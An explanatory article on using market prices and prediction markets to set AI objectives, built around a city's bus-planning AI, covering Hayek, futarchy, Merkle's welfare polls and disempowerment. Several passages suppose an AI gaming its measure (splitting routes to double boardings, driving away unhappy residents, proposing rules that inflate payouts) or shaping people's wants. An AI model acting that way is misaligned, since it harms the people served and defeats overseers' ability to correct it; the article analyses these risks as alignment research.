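# Using market prices to set the objectives of advanced AI systems

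## The proposal and the economic ideas behind it

Using market prices to set the objectives of advanced AI systems is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A system's objective is the goal or quantity its designers want it to advance. Designers normally specify this objective before the system starts work. Under this proposal, the system would instead take it from market prices, which change as people trade on new wants and new information. The idea has no founding paper but appears in several separate proposals, some of them made by people who were thinking mainly about how to run a government.

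### What goes wrong with an objective written once

An AI's objective can be wrong from the start. In *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gives the standard sort of example, in which an AI told to cure cancer may work out that the most reliable method is to kill everyone first. If its designer rules out killing, the AI may put people in permanent cryogenic storage instead. The blog post *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* (2015) describes the general pattern. Someone builds a measure that seems to match their values well and applies a powerful optimiser to it. Some of what went into the measure was only correlated with what they cared about, and the optimisation breaks that correlation. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people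 really want) tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

An objective that is right at first can also go out of date. Carroll, Foote and colleagues write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that current alignment methods treat human preferences as static and model them with a single reward function, the score that an AI learns to maximise. But preferences change, and it is unclear whether the AI should serve people's past, present or future selves. A second difficulty they raise is that an AI's behaviour may influence what people prefer. A price that follows people's changing wants might ease the first difficulty. It does nothing about the second, and may make it worse, because an AI whose objective depends on people's current wants has a reason to change those wants.

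### Hayek and the price of tin

A price is the amount of money at which a buyer and a seller agree to trade. The case for treating it as more than that goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who asked in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) what problem a society must solve to build a rational economic order. He granted that if a single mind held all the relevant facts, only mathematics would remain, and economists had already done it. Their solution requires the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods, which is how much of one a user would give up for a little more of the other, to be the same in all their uses. Suppose a tinsmith would trade a kilo of tin for two kilos of copper, while a cannery would give five kilos of copper for it. Moving tin to the cannery and copper to the tinsmith can leave both better off, so a planner should keep moving metal until the two rates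 are equal.

No one person has all the facts, though. Each knows about their own work, as the smith does about the smithy or the manager about the cannery, and much of what they know will be out of date by next week. Hayek's followers call this "local knowledge", but Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* points out that he never used the term himself. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* therefore treats the economic problem as mainly one of "rapid adaptation to changes in the particular circumstances of time and place."

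Hayek uses tin as an example. If a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin do not need to know which of these happened, which Hayek thought very significant. They only need to know that some of the tin they used to consume now earns more elsewhere, and to economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so people who have never bought tin also adjust without knowing about the original change.

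Hayek's argument appeals to people who have to write an objective for an AI because they are in the planner's position, trying to put into one formula what millions of people know about their own circumstances. But the tin users in his example already have their own purposes. They learn from the price what tin is worth to other people, and they decide for themselves what to make with it. The proposal instead makes the price itself the purpose. Hayek gives good reason to think that a price can gather scattered knowledge quickly, but no reason to think that a higher price or a larger volume of sales is a good goal. Each version of the proposal needs its own argument for that.

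### Prices as forecasts, and a city that plans its buses

Prediction markets are designed to produce forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event or measurement. The simplest contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event is 60 percent likely expects an average payout of 60 cents, and so gains by buying below that price and selling above it. The price at which buying and selling balance is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe a contract on a resignation at the Pentagon by the end of August 2003. Its early price implied a 40 percent chance, and the price then moved from day to day with the news.

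The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that little existing theory supported reading a prediction market price as a probability. In reply, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, set out conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief, and showed that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. This result concerns what traders believe, so if most of them share a mistake, the price will reflect it.

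A contract can also pay out on a quantity, and its price then approximates the average value that traders expect. Suppose a city has given the planning of its buses to an AI. Each December, residents rate the year on a scale from 0 to 1. A contract pays its holder the average rating in dollars, so an average of 0.58 would pay 58 cents. This average is the welfare measure, the number that determines the payout. Settlement is the step at which the city calculates the average and traders get their money. In spring the contract trades at $0.62. A trader who has reason to expect 0.66 buys, hoping for a profit of four cents on each contract, which pushes the price up a little.

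Now the AI considers running night buses. Two more markets open, both on the same December average. The first cancels all trades and refunds the money unless the city adopts night buses, and the second does so unless the city rejects them. Economists call these conditional markets. The price is $0.64 in the first and $0.61 in the second. Traders therefore expect residents to rate the year 0.03 higher with night buses than without them, so an AI that used these prices to choose policies would run the buses.

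The three prices have to fit together. If each of them is an average of what the same traders expect, the price of the plain contract must equal the two conditional prices weighted by the chance of adoption, which we can write as *q*:

0.64*q* + 0.61(1 − *q*) = 0.62

This gives *q* = 1/3. The traders think that night buses would please people but that the city will probably not adopt them. If the chance of adoption increased, the price of the plain contract would rise towards $0.64 even if no one changed their mind about buses.

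### Three versions of the proposal

The first version has the AI aim at a number that markets already produce, such as a price or sales revenue. In 2016, Buterin reported interest in using interest rates, the price of borrowing money, as an objective function for organisations that prediction markets would govern. Less formal suggestions include an AI that may make paperclips only as long as a paperclip still sells for one cent. For the bus AI, the obvious candidate is fare revenue. This approach is attractive because the market already exists and the people in it are spending their own money for their own reasons.

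The weakness is that market prices leave out whatever people do not trade. Gross domestic product (GDP), which values a country's output largely at market prices, is the best-known total of this kind, and a comment under *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* shows how an optimiser could inflate it. Looking after one's own child at home adds nothing to GDP. If two parents pay each other to do what each would otherwise have done at home, GDP rises, although the same work gets done. The commenter still thought GDP per person was one of the best available measures of how a country is doing, but optimising hard for it would put pressure on people to turn small, everyday unpaid tasks into paid work.

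The bus contract belongs to the second version, in which a market is built to forecast welfare. This version comes from futarchy, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson has described in a series of papers since 2000. Under the proposal in Hanson's *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and a policy becomes law when betting market prices clearly indicate that it would raise the measure. Hanson expects such markets to draw out what people know because anyone who spots a mistaken price can make money by trading against it, which moves the price towards the right value. His examples include orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts, and betting markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. The journal version, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), works through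 thirty-three design issues.

Ralph Merkle, the cryptographer whose hash trees underlie many blockchains, thought it a weakness that futarchy still relied on ordinary voting to choose its goals. In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, Merkle (2016) replaced the legislature's measure with an annual poll in which every citizen rates the past year from 0 to 1, and had the markets forecast the results. His contract looks many years ahead, while the bus contract stops at one December. CoinDesk dates the paper to May 2016 and reports that it grew out of his sense that people lacked trust in existing institutions. Somewhat like the tin users in Hayek's example, a resident who has had a bad year can say so without knowing whether the buses or the rents were to blame. Traders have to work out the cause, and they lose money if they get it wrong.

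Hanson and Merkle were both designing governments, but Buterin compared Merkle's measure to the problem of giving a superintelligent AI its objective and treated the two as closely related. According to Buterin, Merkle's scheme needs a measure that rises with progress and with what people want, and falls as existential risks grow. It must also be easy enough to measure that measuring it does not become a political fight. The market does not supply this measure, so someone has to choose it first.

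This makes the second version less flexible than it first appears. Traders revise their forecasts hourly and residents revise their answers every year, but the question on the December form stays as its author wrote it. *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* asks why people who fear an AI with a written-down measure so often like futarchy, which also has an indifferent optimiser pursue one. Participants in its discussion replied that futarchy works at human speed, that people can ignore ridiculous results, and that a democratic process keeps correcting the measure, whereas nobody could correct an AI's objective after launch. These are fair answers for a slow human government. If a fast AI carries out the decisions, the argument about speed no longer applies, and the other two hold only as long as people can overrule the system and rewrite its measure, a power that a moving price does not give them.

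**AIs that sell to people.** In the third version, AI systems earn money from human buyers, whose spending replaces a written reward. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) briefly suggest that a designer could replace the explicit reward function with a class of "consumers" who bid for the states of the world they want. They add that this might suit training on feedback from people who disagree with one another. Pallavi Sudhir also lists a current project on training AI with feedback from information markets, where information is bought and sold. Most of the 2025 paper is about AI systems built internally as markets, in which small programs bid against each other for the right to act, whereas the proposal here is about an AI that takes its objective from a market outside itself.

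Payment in such a system works backwards from the consumer. If one more hour of a driver's time would let a night-bus AI sell four more rides at $2 each, it can bid up to $8 for that hour. Whoever supplies the driver can work out what to pay for training and uniforms in the same way. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that, once trading partners are fixed, this calculation is the chain rule of calculus. Each agent values an input by multiplying the market prices of its outputs by the rate at which the input turns into them. If residents lose interest in night buses, the $2 fare falls, and so does every bid further up the chain, without anyone having to rewrite an objective.

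People who work on alignment disagree sharply about whether using market prices to set an AI's objectives would produce an AI that anyone should want. Critics argue that real markets cause large-scale harm that nobody asked for, that every attempt to prevent it has loopholes, and that a sufficiently capable and malicious participant would find them. They add that paying for good things is hard when the seller can simply label a thing good. Defenders reply that markets generally do what their consumers want and fail mostly because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, checking and enforcing a deal. They say the designer of a virtual market can remove some of these costs by construction, including those behind externalities, which are effects on people who are not party to a trade. To address the labelling problem, they would make humans the consumers. Buyers can still be tricked,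 but buyers who know this will pay for information about what they are buying. If any method of overseeing AI systems works at all, buyers will use it to get this information, and the AIs will learn to expect a reward that changes as the buyers learn.

Some critics go further and say such a design is certain to end in catastrophe, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this. The defence, however, shows only that people would want to buy oversight. It leaves open whether any oversight would be worth buying, and how buyers who cannot judge the AI's product could judge the inspector's. Designing the system so that it has no externalities is also harder than it sounds. Night buses, for example, wake people along the route who never buy a ticket. The city can charge the bus AI for the noise, but only after someone has noticed it and set a price for it, and that price is another part of the objective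 written by hand.

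## What a price says about people's wants, and whose wants it counts

We can set the noise aside for now and consider only the riders. Three people are waiting for the last bus. The ride home is worth $9 to the first, $4 to the second and $2 to the third. Carrying them costs nothing extra because the bus runs anyway. At a fare of $2, all three board and the operator collects $6. The fare equals what the ride is worth to the third passenger, whom economists call the marginal buyer because they wouldn't ride if the fare were slightly higher. It shows only that the other two would pay at least $2.

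If a bus charges $2 and carries three riders who would be willing to pay $9, $4 and $2, an AI that valued the service by its takings would put it at $6, although it is worth $15 to the riders. An AI that tried to maximise its takings would do more damage. With one fare for everybody, it would charge $9 and carry one rider, because a $4 fare would bring in only $8 from two, and the other two people would be left at the stop. Competition normally prevents this because a rival could offer the ride for less, but there is no rival in a city that has given all its bus planning to one system.

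The price of an asset, such as a share in a bus company, is harder to interpret, because buyers are paying for money they will receive later. Suppose investors expect a share to bring in $110 a year from now and want a return of 10 percent, part interest and part compensation for risk. They will pay 110/1.10, or $100. If the share then rises to $105, they may have raised their forecast to $115.50. Or they may still expect $110 but now accept a return of 4.8 percent, because interest rates fell or because risk bothers them less. The price alone does not show which of these happened. Only the first reflects a change in what investors expect from the bus company, and even then they may simply expect it to charge higher fares.

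The price of the December contract is a forecast, so it depends on what traders believe and hardly at all on what they want. A trader who expects high ratings will buy whether she loves the night buses or has never taken one. The residents' wants affect the price only through the ratings. A few people trade for other reasons. For example, a café owner whose takings fall in bad years might sell the contract for slightly less than she thinks it is worth, as insurance.

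None of these prices shows what buyers intend. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI might align with, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, interests and values. Prices reflect revealed preferences, the wants that people show by what they choose. Suppose muggings make residents afraid to walk home, so more of them pay for the night bus. They intend to get home safely, and many would prefer streetlights, but a new nightclub could raise demand for the bus by the same amount. Hayek's tin users could ignore the reason for a price change, but an AI that decides what a city should build has to know the reason, because more buses are not the right response to muggings.

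### Inferring wants from choices

One argument for relying on revealed preference is that people who spend their own money bear the cost of a bad choice. Gabriel adds that an AI can observe behaviour as it happens, and that welfare economists have long studied this kind of inference. Purchases can also reflect moral views. For example, Korinek (2019) writes in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the market will supply eggs from humanely kept hens if enough shoppers want them. This works only when shoppers know how the hens live, and Korinek concludes that prices offer some hints about what people value but fall well short of a full account.

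Machine learning researchers usually make the inference with a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain and criticise. It gives the probability that a person makes choice *c* as

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[U(*c*)])

Here E[U(*c*)] is the expected utility of the choice, which measures how much the person wants its likely results, and β is how reliably they pick what they want more. At β = 0 they choose at random. Suppose a resident takes the bus on three nights out of four and walks on the fourth. The odds are 3 to 1, so β times the difference in expected utility between the two is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Her choices determine only this product. She may strongly prefer the bus but choose carelessly, or slightly prefer it and choose carefully. She may even prefer walking and tend to pick what she wants less, in which case β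 is negative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that favouring simpler models of human decisions does not rule out this last, absurd reading.

Prices are more useful here than critics acknowledge. If the fare varies, an AI can look for the fare at which a rider takes the bus half the time. She then values the two options equally, whatever β is, so that fare measures the value of the ride to her in dollars. To rule out the absurd reading, the designer need only assume that people would rather keep their money than lose it. But as Gabriel points out, choices are informative about the situations people encounter, and emergencies are rare. Ordinary fares give little idea of what residents would want from the buses during a flood.

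Gabriel's deeper objection is that even a perfectly measured preference may be the wrong basis for directing an AI. People want things that harm them, through addiction or because they do not know better. A gambler, for example, may offer the most for a late bus to the casino. People also have preferences about how others live, some of them malicious. A man may offer the same amount to keep the bus off his street whether he wants to sleep or dislikes the people who ride it. People also adapt to what they have. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation. In a district that has had no evening buses for twenty years, residents will have turned down evening jobs and stopped thinking about them, so they may offer little for a bus that would change their lives.

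An obvious fix is to use informed preferences, meaning what people would choose if they were rational and knew the facts. This might deal with the shopper who doesn't know how the hens live. Gabriel notes that it does little about malice, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Gabriel also notes that an AI can't read informed preferences directly from behaviour, so it has to correct for ignorance and irrationality. If the AI follows prices, its designer would have to specify that correction.

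Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right starting point. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that what someone says they would enjoy can differ from what they think best overall. In their example, most users might say they would personally enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, but they may not think such an AI should exist once they consider the law and the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role and are agreed by the people affected, and to treat preferences as information about what those people care about. A bus planner would then consult fares without trying to maximise them. Agreed standards can still go out of date, like any other written objective.

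### Showing an AI or telling it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people instruct an AI better by their choices or by their words. They recruited US adults online and analysed data from 267 of them. Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still on view, participants spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI that would later choose for them. They could earn money from the AI's decisions, which gave them a reason to write well. They then made 13 new, similar choices. The experimenters gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions, and counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly.

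The copy given a person's choices was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the copy given the person's written instructions and 65 percent for a copy given no information about the person. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they came from the less obvious pairs. The instructions seem to have done worse because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, the score rose to 73 percent. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's.

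Results varied from person to person, with choices working better for 46 percent of people, instructions for 28 percent, and the two tying for the rest. People were also poor judges of which suited them. Leaving out the ties, 56 percent handed their decisions to the better copy, which is not statistically different from chance. Choices had their largest advantage among people whose decisions departed most often from expected utility theory, for example by taking a sure sum over a gamble but switching to the gamble when the chances of both shrank by the same factor. Ellis and Huang got similar results with GPT-5.4, but when the models were given choices and instructions that conflicted, Claude followed the instructions in 67 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49 percent.

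This is decent evidence that an AI can learn what someone will choose from a few examples, but weaker evidence for using prices. The experiment scored both copies against later choices, which favours the copy that had seen choices, and it counted a correct prediction of a self-destructive gamble as a success. Ellis and Huang point to cases such as impatience, where people's words and actions may differ and their true preference is unclear. Each copy also saw one person's decisions with both options in view, whereas a fare combines the decisions of thousands of people and omits those who saw the price and walked home.

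### Ten residents and one bus

Suppose ten people live on a street where the city might run a late bus. Nine of them would each pay $2 to have it, and the tenth would pay $30 not to. A majority of nine to one wants the bus, but the nine would pay only $18 in total, so it loses if the city goes by how much people would pay.

The money total treats every dollar alike, although a dollar matters less to someone who has many. Economists often represent this by making utility the logarithm of income, so that a small sum *x* changes the utility of a person with income *y* by about *x*/*y*. If the nine each have income *y* and the tenth has 10*y*, the nine together gain 18/*y* and the tenth loses 30/(10*y*), or 3/*y*. His $30 then counts as about $3 of theirs, and the bus raises total utility. If he earned the same as his neighbours, his $30 would count in full and the bus would lower total utility,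 whatever the vote. The bus raises total utility only if his income is more than about 1.7 times theirs.

A respectable argument for using the money total is that the tenth resident could give each of the others $3 to do without the bus. All ten would then be better off than if it ran, because he would spend $27 on quiet worth $30 to him and the others would each get more than the bus was worth to them. But an AI that follows the larger sum cancels the bus without paying anybody. Korinek argues that efficiency can be cleanly separated from distribution only if the state can compensate losers without distorting anyone's behaviour, which it cannot do in practice, or if nobody minds who gets the money. Most people do mind, and he expects most to give more weight to a dollar that a minimum-wage worker loses than to a dollar that a billionaire gains.

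Choosing the weights means choosing a social welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well everyone does. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, show that adding up consumption is one special case, in which an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody. Another, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on how well the worst-off person does. A designer who makes the money total the AI's objective has therefore picked a welfare function, perhaps without noticing.

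Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest a way to keep the market but stop wealth from determining how much each person can bid. Each user's AI agent would start with the same amount of a special currency and bid for shared resources on the user's behalf. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a result fair if nobody would swap what they got for somebody else's share. On the ten-person street, the tenth resident could still outbid his neighbours, but only by giving up other things he wanted. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a more capable agent may bid better with the same budget, and that people without agents would need some other way to have their preferences counted. The city would also have to stop residents from selling the currency for dollars, or the tenth resident could buy his neighbours' currency.

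Wealth has a different effect in the December market. A rich trader can move the price further than a poor one, but her trades reflect her belief about the residents' ratings, and each resident's rating counts once.

### The welfare theorem and the things nobody sells

The first welfare theorem is a general result in favour of market outcomes. It states that, under demanding conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome where making anyone better off would make someone else worse off. Everything people care about must have a price, buyers and sellers must be too small to influence prices, they must know what they are trading, and each person must always want a little more of something.

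The proof shows why these conditions matter. Suppose people only swap goods they already have, and some rearrangement of those goods would help Ann and hurt no one. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and had money left for something they wanted. Together, the new bundles must then cost more than all the goods in the economy. But they consist of those same goods, so no such rearrangement exists. If quiet has no price, though, the sum leaves it out, and the argument fails for any change that trades quiet for something else.

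Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't determine who ends up with what. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market reaches the outcome a planner would choose by maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utility. Each person's weight is one divided by the utility they get from an extra dollar. If utility is logarithmic, the weight is proportional to income, so the tenth resident counts ten times as much as any of his neighbours. Korinek adds that the theorem concerns the allocation of existing resources and gives no reason to expect markets to steer invention in a good direction, which is a serious gap if the AI's job is to invent things.

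Prices on the bus route leave out the value of quiet to the people who live along it. Korinek and Balwit call an AI directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation system that keeps users engaged, as its operator intends, but also makes politics more polarised. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly describes alignment as a relation between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. A bus AI that fills its seats but wakes the street is directly aligned at best. Korinek and Balwit want it to weigh the noise against the value of the rides, so some noise may be acceptable.

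The standard remedies are a tax on the harm, a limit on it, or tradable permits. On the ten-person street, an AI that considers only fares runs the bus as long as the trip costs less than $18, because the tenth resident has no way to buy quiet. If the city charges the AI the $30 he would pay for quiet, the bus stops, but this charge weights his sleep by his wealth again. The city could instead charge $3, on the ground that his sleep should count the same as anyone else's. Korinek accepts that such remedies require a political choice about what the harm is worth.

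Some losses are hard to price even in principle. When a driver loses her job to automation, the wages saved appear in her employer's accounts. Korinek notes that she also loses things she cannot buy separately, including company, structure, status and a sense of purpose. Gabriel names friendship, justice and the environment among the things that markets miss or obviously misprice.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a share price can omit what matters even to the people who own the shares. They were answering Milton Friedman's view that a company should make money and let its shareholders spend it on whatever causes they like. That works when shareholders can undo a harm for no more than the company gained by causing it. Suppose a bus company saves $100,000 a year by keeping old diesel engines, whose smoke does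 $300,000 of damage to people's health. Shareholders who care half as much about their neighbours' losses as about their own money would rather give up the $100,000. Yet the share price is higher with the old engines, so an AI told to maximise it would keep them. In Hart and Zingales's own example, Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines, and not selling them may be far cheaper than paying for gun control afterwards. They propose that shareholders vote on such questions, but votes go with shares, so the largest owners would still count most.

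### When AIs earn and spend

Prices reflect people's wants only to the extent that those people have money to spend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this influence on prices without any AI seizing power. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US gross domestic product, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Firms serve people because people have money, and people have money mainly because they can work. If AIs do the work, wages shrink and households buy less, while AIs make more of the decisions about what to buy and build. People might remain comfortable while their share of demand falls towards nothing, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

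When this makes electricity more expensive, the bus AI runs fewer electric night buses. That makes sense if the power has gone to a hospital or a bakery. But the price would be the same if the power had gone to AIs pursuing projects of no use to any person, and residents would then have lost their buses for nothing.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that describes itself as very rough, disputes the economic argument that AIs would displace human buyers. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, they can multiply as fast as people can build computers, and competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI wages. Human buyers would then continue to decide what is worth producing, though the notes concede that the money would probably belong to a small fraction of humanity.

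The disagreement is about who ends up owning the income. If the notes are right about that, human wants of some kind will continue to move prices, but that doesn't make prices a good guide to what people in general want. If the nine residents of the street lost their jobs and their incomes fell to a tenth of what they were, each would, with logarithmic utility, pay about 20 cents for the late bus. They would want it as much as before, but together they would offer $1.80 against the tenth resident's $30.

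Ownership alone may not make prices reflect people's wants either, if people let AIs do their shopping. The notes mention this as a way to rescue the original argument, since imperfectly aligned AIs could fail to represent people's interests when buying for them. In the experiment by Ellis and Huang, a model that had seen 13 of a person's choices still mispredicted about 31 percent of the hard choices. Random mistakes would largely cancel out across a city, but a shared bias, such as a preference for one seller's products, would affect the price, and people would mistake that price for evidence of what shoppers wanted.

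This is still a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of US GDP has barely moved in over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of this kind assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI will keep improving without interruption. If the change comes, it will affect some prices before others. Bus fares should be among the last affected, because only people need to ride buses. The prices of electricity and land, both of which a bus planner has to buy, are more exposed because AIs and people compete for the same supply.

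## Choosing an existing price or building a market

The city now has to pick the number its bus AI will follow. It could use an existing price or sales figure, or set up its own market. The table compares four candidates.

| Candidate | What it measures | How often it changes | Who trades | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index or token price | What investors will pay for future income or resale | Every few seconds during trading | Investors | Nothing; holders receive any dividends and whatever the next buyer pays |
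| Fare revenue | What riders have paid | Daily | Riders | The operator's accounts |
| Prediction market on the December rating | The average rating that traders expect | With each trade | Anyone who thinks the price is wrong | The December poll |
| Two conditional markets | The rating that traders expect with and without one action | With each trade | Anyone who thinks either price is wrong | The poll in one market, a refund in the other |

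An existing price is cheap and quick to use. In Hanson's example, the charter of a company called OldTek requires the board to dismiss the chief executive if the shares would clearly be worth more without him. People trade ordinary OldTek shares for cash in two extra markets. Trades in the first count only if he leaves by the end of the quarter, and trades in the second count only if he stays. Nobody has to invent a measure of success or work out a payout, because the buyer ends up with a real share. This suits a company whose owners want a higher share price, but a city's residents have no such common aim. The price of a blockchain token that pays no income is an even weaker guide, because it depends entirely on what later buyers will pay.

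In *Merkle's Futarchy*, a blog post about Merkle's design, Hanson says he is more comfortable with measures tied to the reason an organisation exists, such as attendance for a conference or the number of people a charity helps. The obvious equivalent for buses is the number of boardings, but an AI told to increase it could split a direct route in two and make everyone change in the middle. Each passenger would then board twice, doubling the count while making the journey worse. Fare revenue might reveal some of the damage, because annoyed riders can stop paying, but it leaves out the effects on neighbours. If the city builds its own market, it can include those effects, but it has to decide how to do so.

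### From a proposal to a payout

Suppose the council has chosen the December rating as its measure, and an exchange has opened the two markets on night buses, with prices of $0.64 for adoption and $0.61 for rejection as before. A trader who expects a rating of 0.66 with night buses buys 100 contracts in the adoption market for $64. If the city runs the buses and the average rating is 0.66, she receives $66. If the city rejects them, she gets her $64 back whatever the rating, so she only needs to estimate the rating if the buses run.

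Hanson also describes a way to do this without refunds. For $1, a bank sells a set of four contracts. If the city adopts night buses, one of them pays the rating *W* and another pays 1 − *W*. The other two pay the same amounts if the city rejects the buses. The set always pays exactly $1, so the bank takes no risk. Traders then exchange "*W* if adopted" for some fraction of "$1 if adopted". If the chance of adoption is one third, the first is worth about 21.3 cents and the second about 33.3 cents, which gives

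E[*W* | adopted] = 0.213 / 0.333 = 0.64

The chance of adoption affects both contracts equally and cancels out.

The city then compares the two prices. A small gap may only reflect who traded last, so Hanson requires a clear one. His example rule requires the gap to be at least twice the bid-ask spread in each market, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. The spread is the difference between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. A gap of three cents would pass if both spreads were one cent and fail if they were two. If the gap passes, the city adopts night buses at once, and the exchange cancels all trades in the rejection market. Trading in the adoption market continues until December, when the contracts pay out on the rating. The method also works for more than two options. Hanson suggests that a central bank could run three markets each week, for raising, lowering and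 keeping its interest rate.

Three cents is a large gap for a bus service. If 5,000 people in a city of 500,000 rate their year 0.1 higher because of the night buses, the average rises by 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per contract. Hanson proposes that the markets approve a general policy of using a narrower measure for small decisions. For example, the city could decide each night route by the ratings of people who live near it. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he recommends one standard measure for nearly all big choices and specialised measures only for small ones. But a bus planner makes mostly small choices, so the AI would depend on many narrow measures, each of which is another proxy that somebody has to design.

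### What the contract should measure

Hanson's simplest definition of national welfare is a long-run average of the square root of GDP, with later years counting slightly less. A variant takes the square root for each group of people separately and adds the results, which favours poorer groups. For example, if a group's income rises from 100 to 121, its square root rises from 10 to 11, but the same gain for a group with an income of 10,000 adds only about 0.1. Legislators could then add lifespan, leisure or the environment piece by piece, testing whether each new definition would lead to better decisions than the old one in real or imagined cases.

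Hanson sees no reason for the measure to leave out things that are hard to quantify. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect everything else, so a flat salary can be better. He argues that traders are different because they only make forecasts and have no hidden effort to divert. The measure could therefore include the beauty of a city centre, as ranked by independent commissions, even if the rankings were rough. This is a good argument about traders, but an AI that runs the buses and decides every day which stops to skip is closer to the teacher, because it can put its effort wherever the measure is easiest to raise.

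Merkle's annual poll makes it unnecessary to list the ingredients of welfare. The average rating in year *i* is ACW(*i*), short for annual collective welfare. His contract pays out on DCW(*i*), or democratic collective welfare, which he defines as

DCW(*i*) = 0.05 × ACW(*i*) + 0.95 × DCW(*i*+1)

Each year's DCW includes the next year's, so the contract depends on every future poll, with weights that shrink by 5 percent a year and add up to 1. If residents gave an average of 0.58 in every poll, the contract would be worth 58 cents.

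A contract with no end date needs a way to pay people during their lifetimes. Merkle has a bank sell bonds in pairs for $1, one paying DCW and the other 1 − DCW. Suppose this December's poll averages 0.58. The bank replaces the first bond with 2.9 cents in cash and 95 percent of a bond on next year's DCW, and the second with 2.1 cents and 95 percent of a bond on 1 − next year's DCW. It has now paid out five cents of the dollar, and after ten polls it will have paid out about 40. Pairs also make it easy to bet that a price is too high. A trader who thinks the first bond is worth 72 cents when others will pay 83 can buy a pair, sell that bond, and keep the other, which she values at 28 cents and has in effect bought for 17.

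If the contracts pay in dollars, buyers' money earns no interest for decades. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the payments from a $1 pair are worth only 52.5 cents on the day of the first poll, so hardly anyone would buy one. Hanson's contracts avoid this by paying in units of an asset that grows in value, such as shares in an index fund. If measured welfare is 0.127, the holder receives 0.127 of a share.

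Merkle's measure gives every citizen the same weight, whatever they earn. Having more money gives a person more influence only as a trader. Suppose the late bus leads nine of the street's ten residents to rate their year 0.02 higher and the tenth to rate his 0.1 lower. The total rises by 0.08, so the bus improves the measure, and the $30 the tenth resident would pay to stop it doesn't change the result.

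Hanson doubts that residents would report their feelings accurately. Anyone who wants to influence the average as much as possible should always answer 0 or 1, which turns the poll into a vote on whether the year was good or bad. The nine would then answer 1 and the tenth 0, and the result would no longer reflect how much the noise bothered him. One person in a large city has little to gain from exaggerating, and many might therefore answer accurately, but a residents' association could ask all its members to exaggerate.

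The city also has to decide whose ratings count. Merkle keeps citizens in the average after they die, using a rating they chose in advance, which he expects to be close to 0 for most people. Without such a rule, the average would rise whenever an unusually unhappy person died. Similarly, a bus AI could raise the December average by cutting services to the most dissatisfied district until its residents left, unless the city kept sending them the form. Neither measure includes people who were never members. Merkle acknowledges that his would even favour a war that killed only foreigners, if citizens gained from it, and a city poll would ignore commuters from the next town.

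### Rules that the betting can rewrite

Merkle wants his system to improve itself, so he lets its markets change how it works, including how it adopts proposals and who serves as a judge. They can even change the welfare measure if traders expect the change to raise the original measure, although his summary calls the measure unmodifiable. He thinks significant changes to it are unlikely, because a system with a new measure would stop maximising the old one.

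Hanson objects that this risks what he calls self-supporting rule changes. Suppose somebody proposes counting any resident who does not return the December form as a 1. If existing contracts pay out under whatever definition is in force, traders will expect a higher payout with the new rule than without it. The price in the adoption market will rise and the city will adopt the rule, even though nobody's life has improved. An AI that was free to make proposals would have a strong incentive to look for rules like this.

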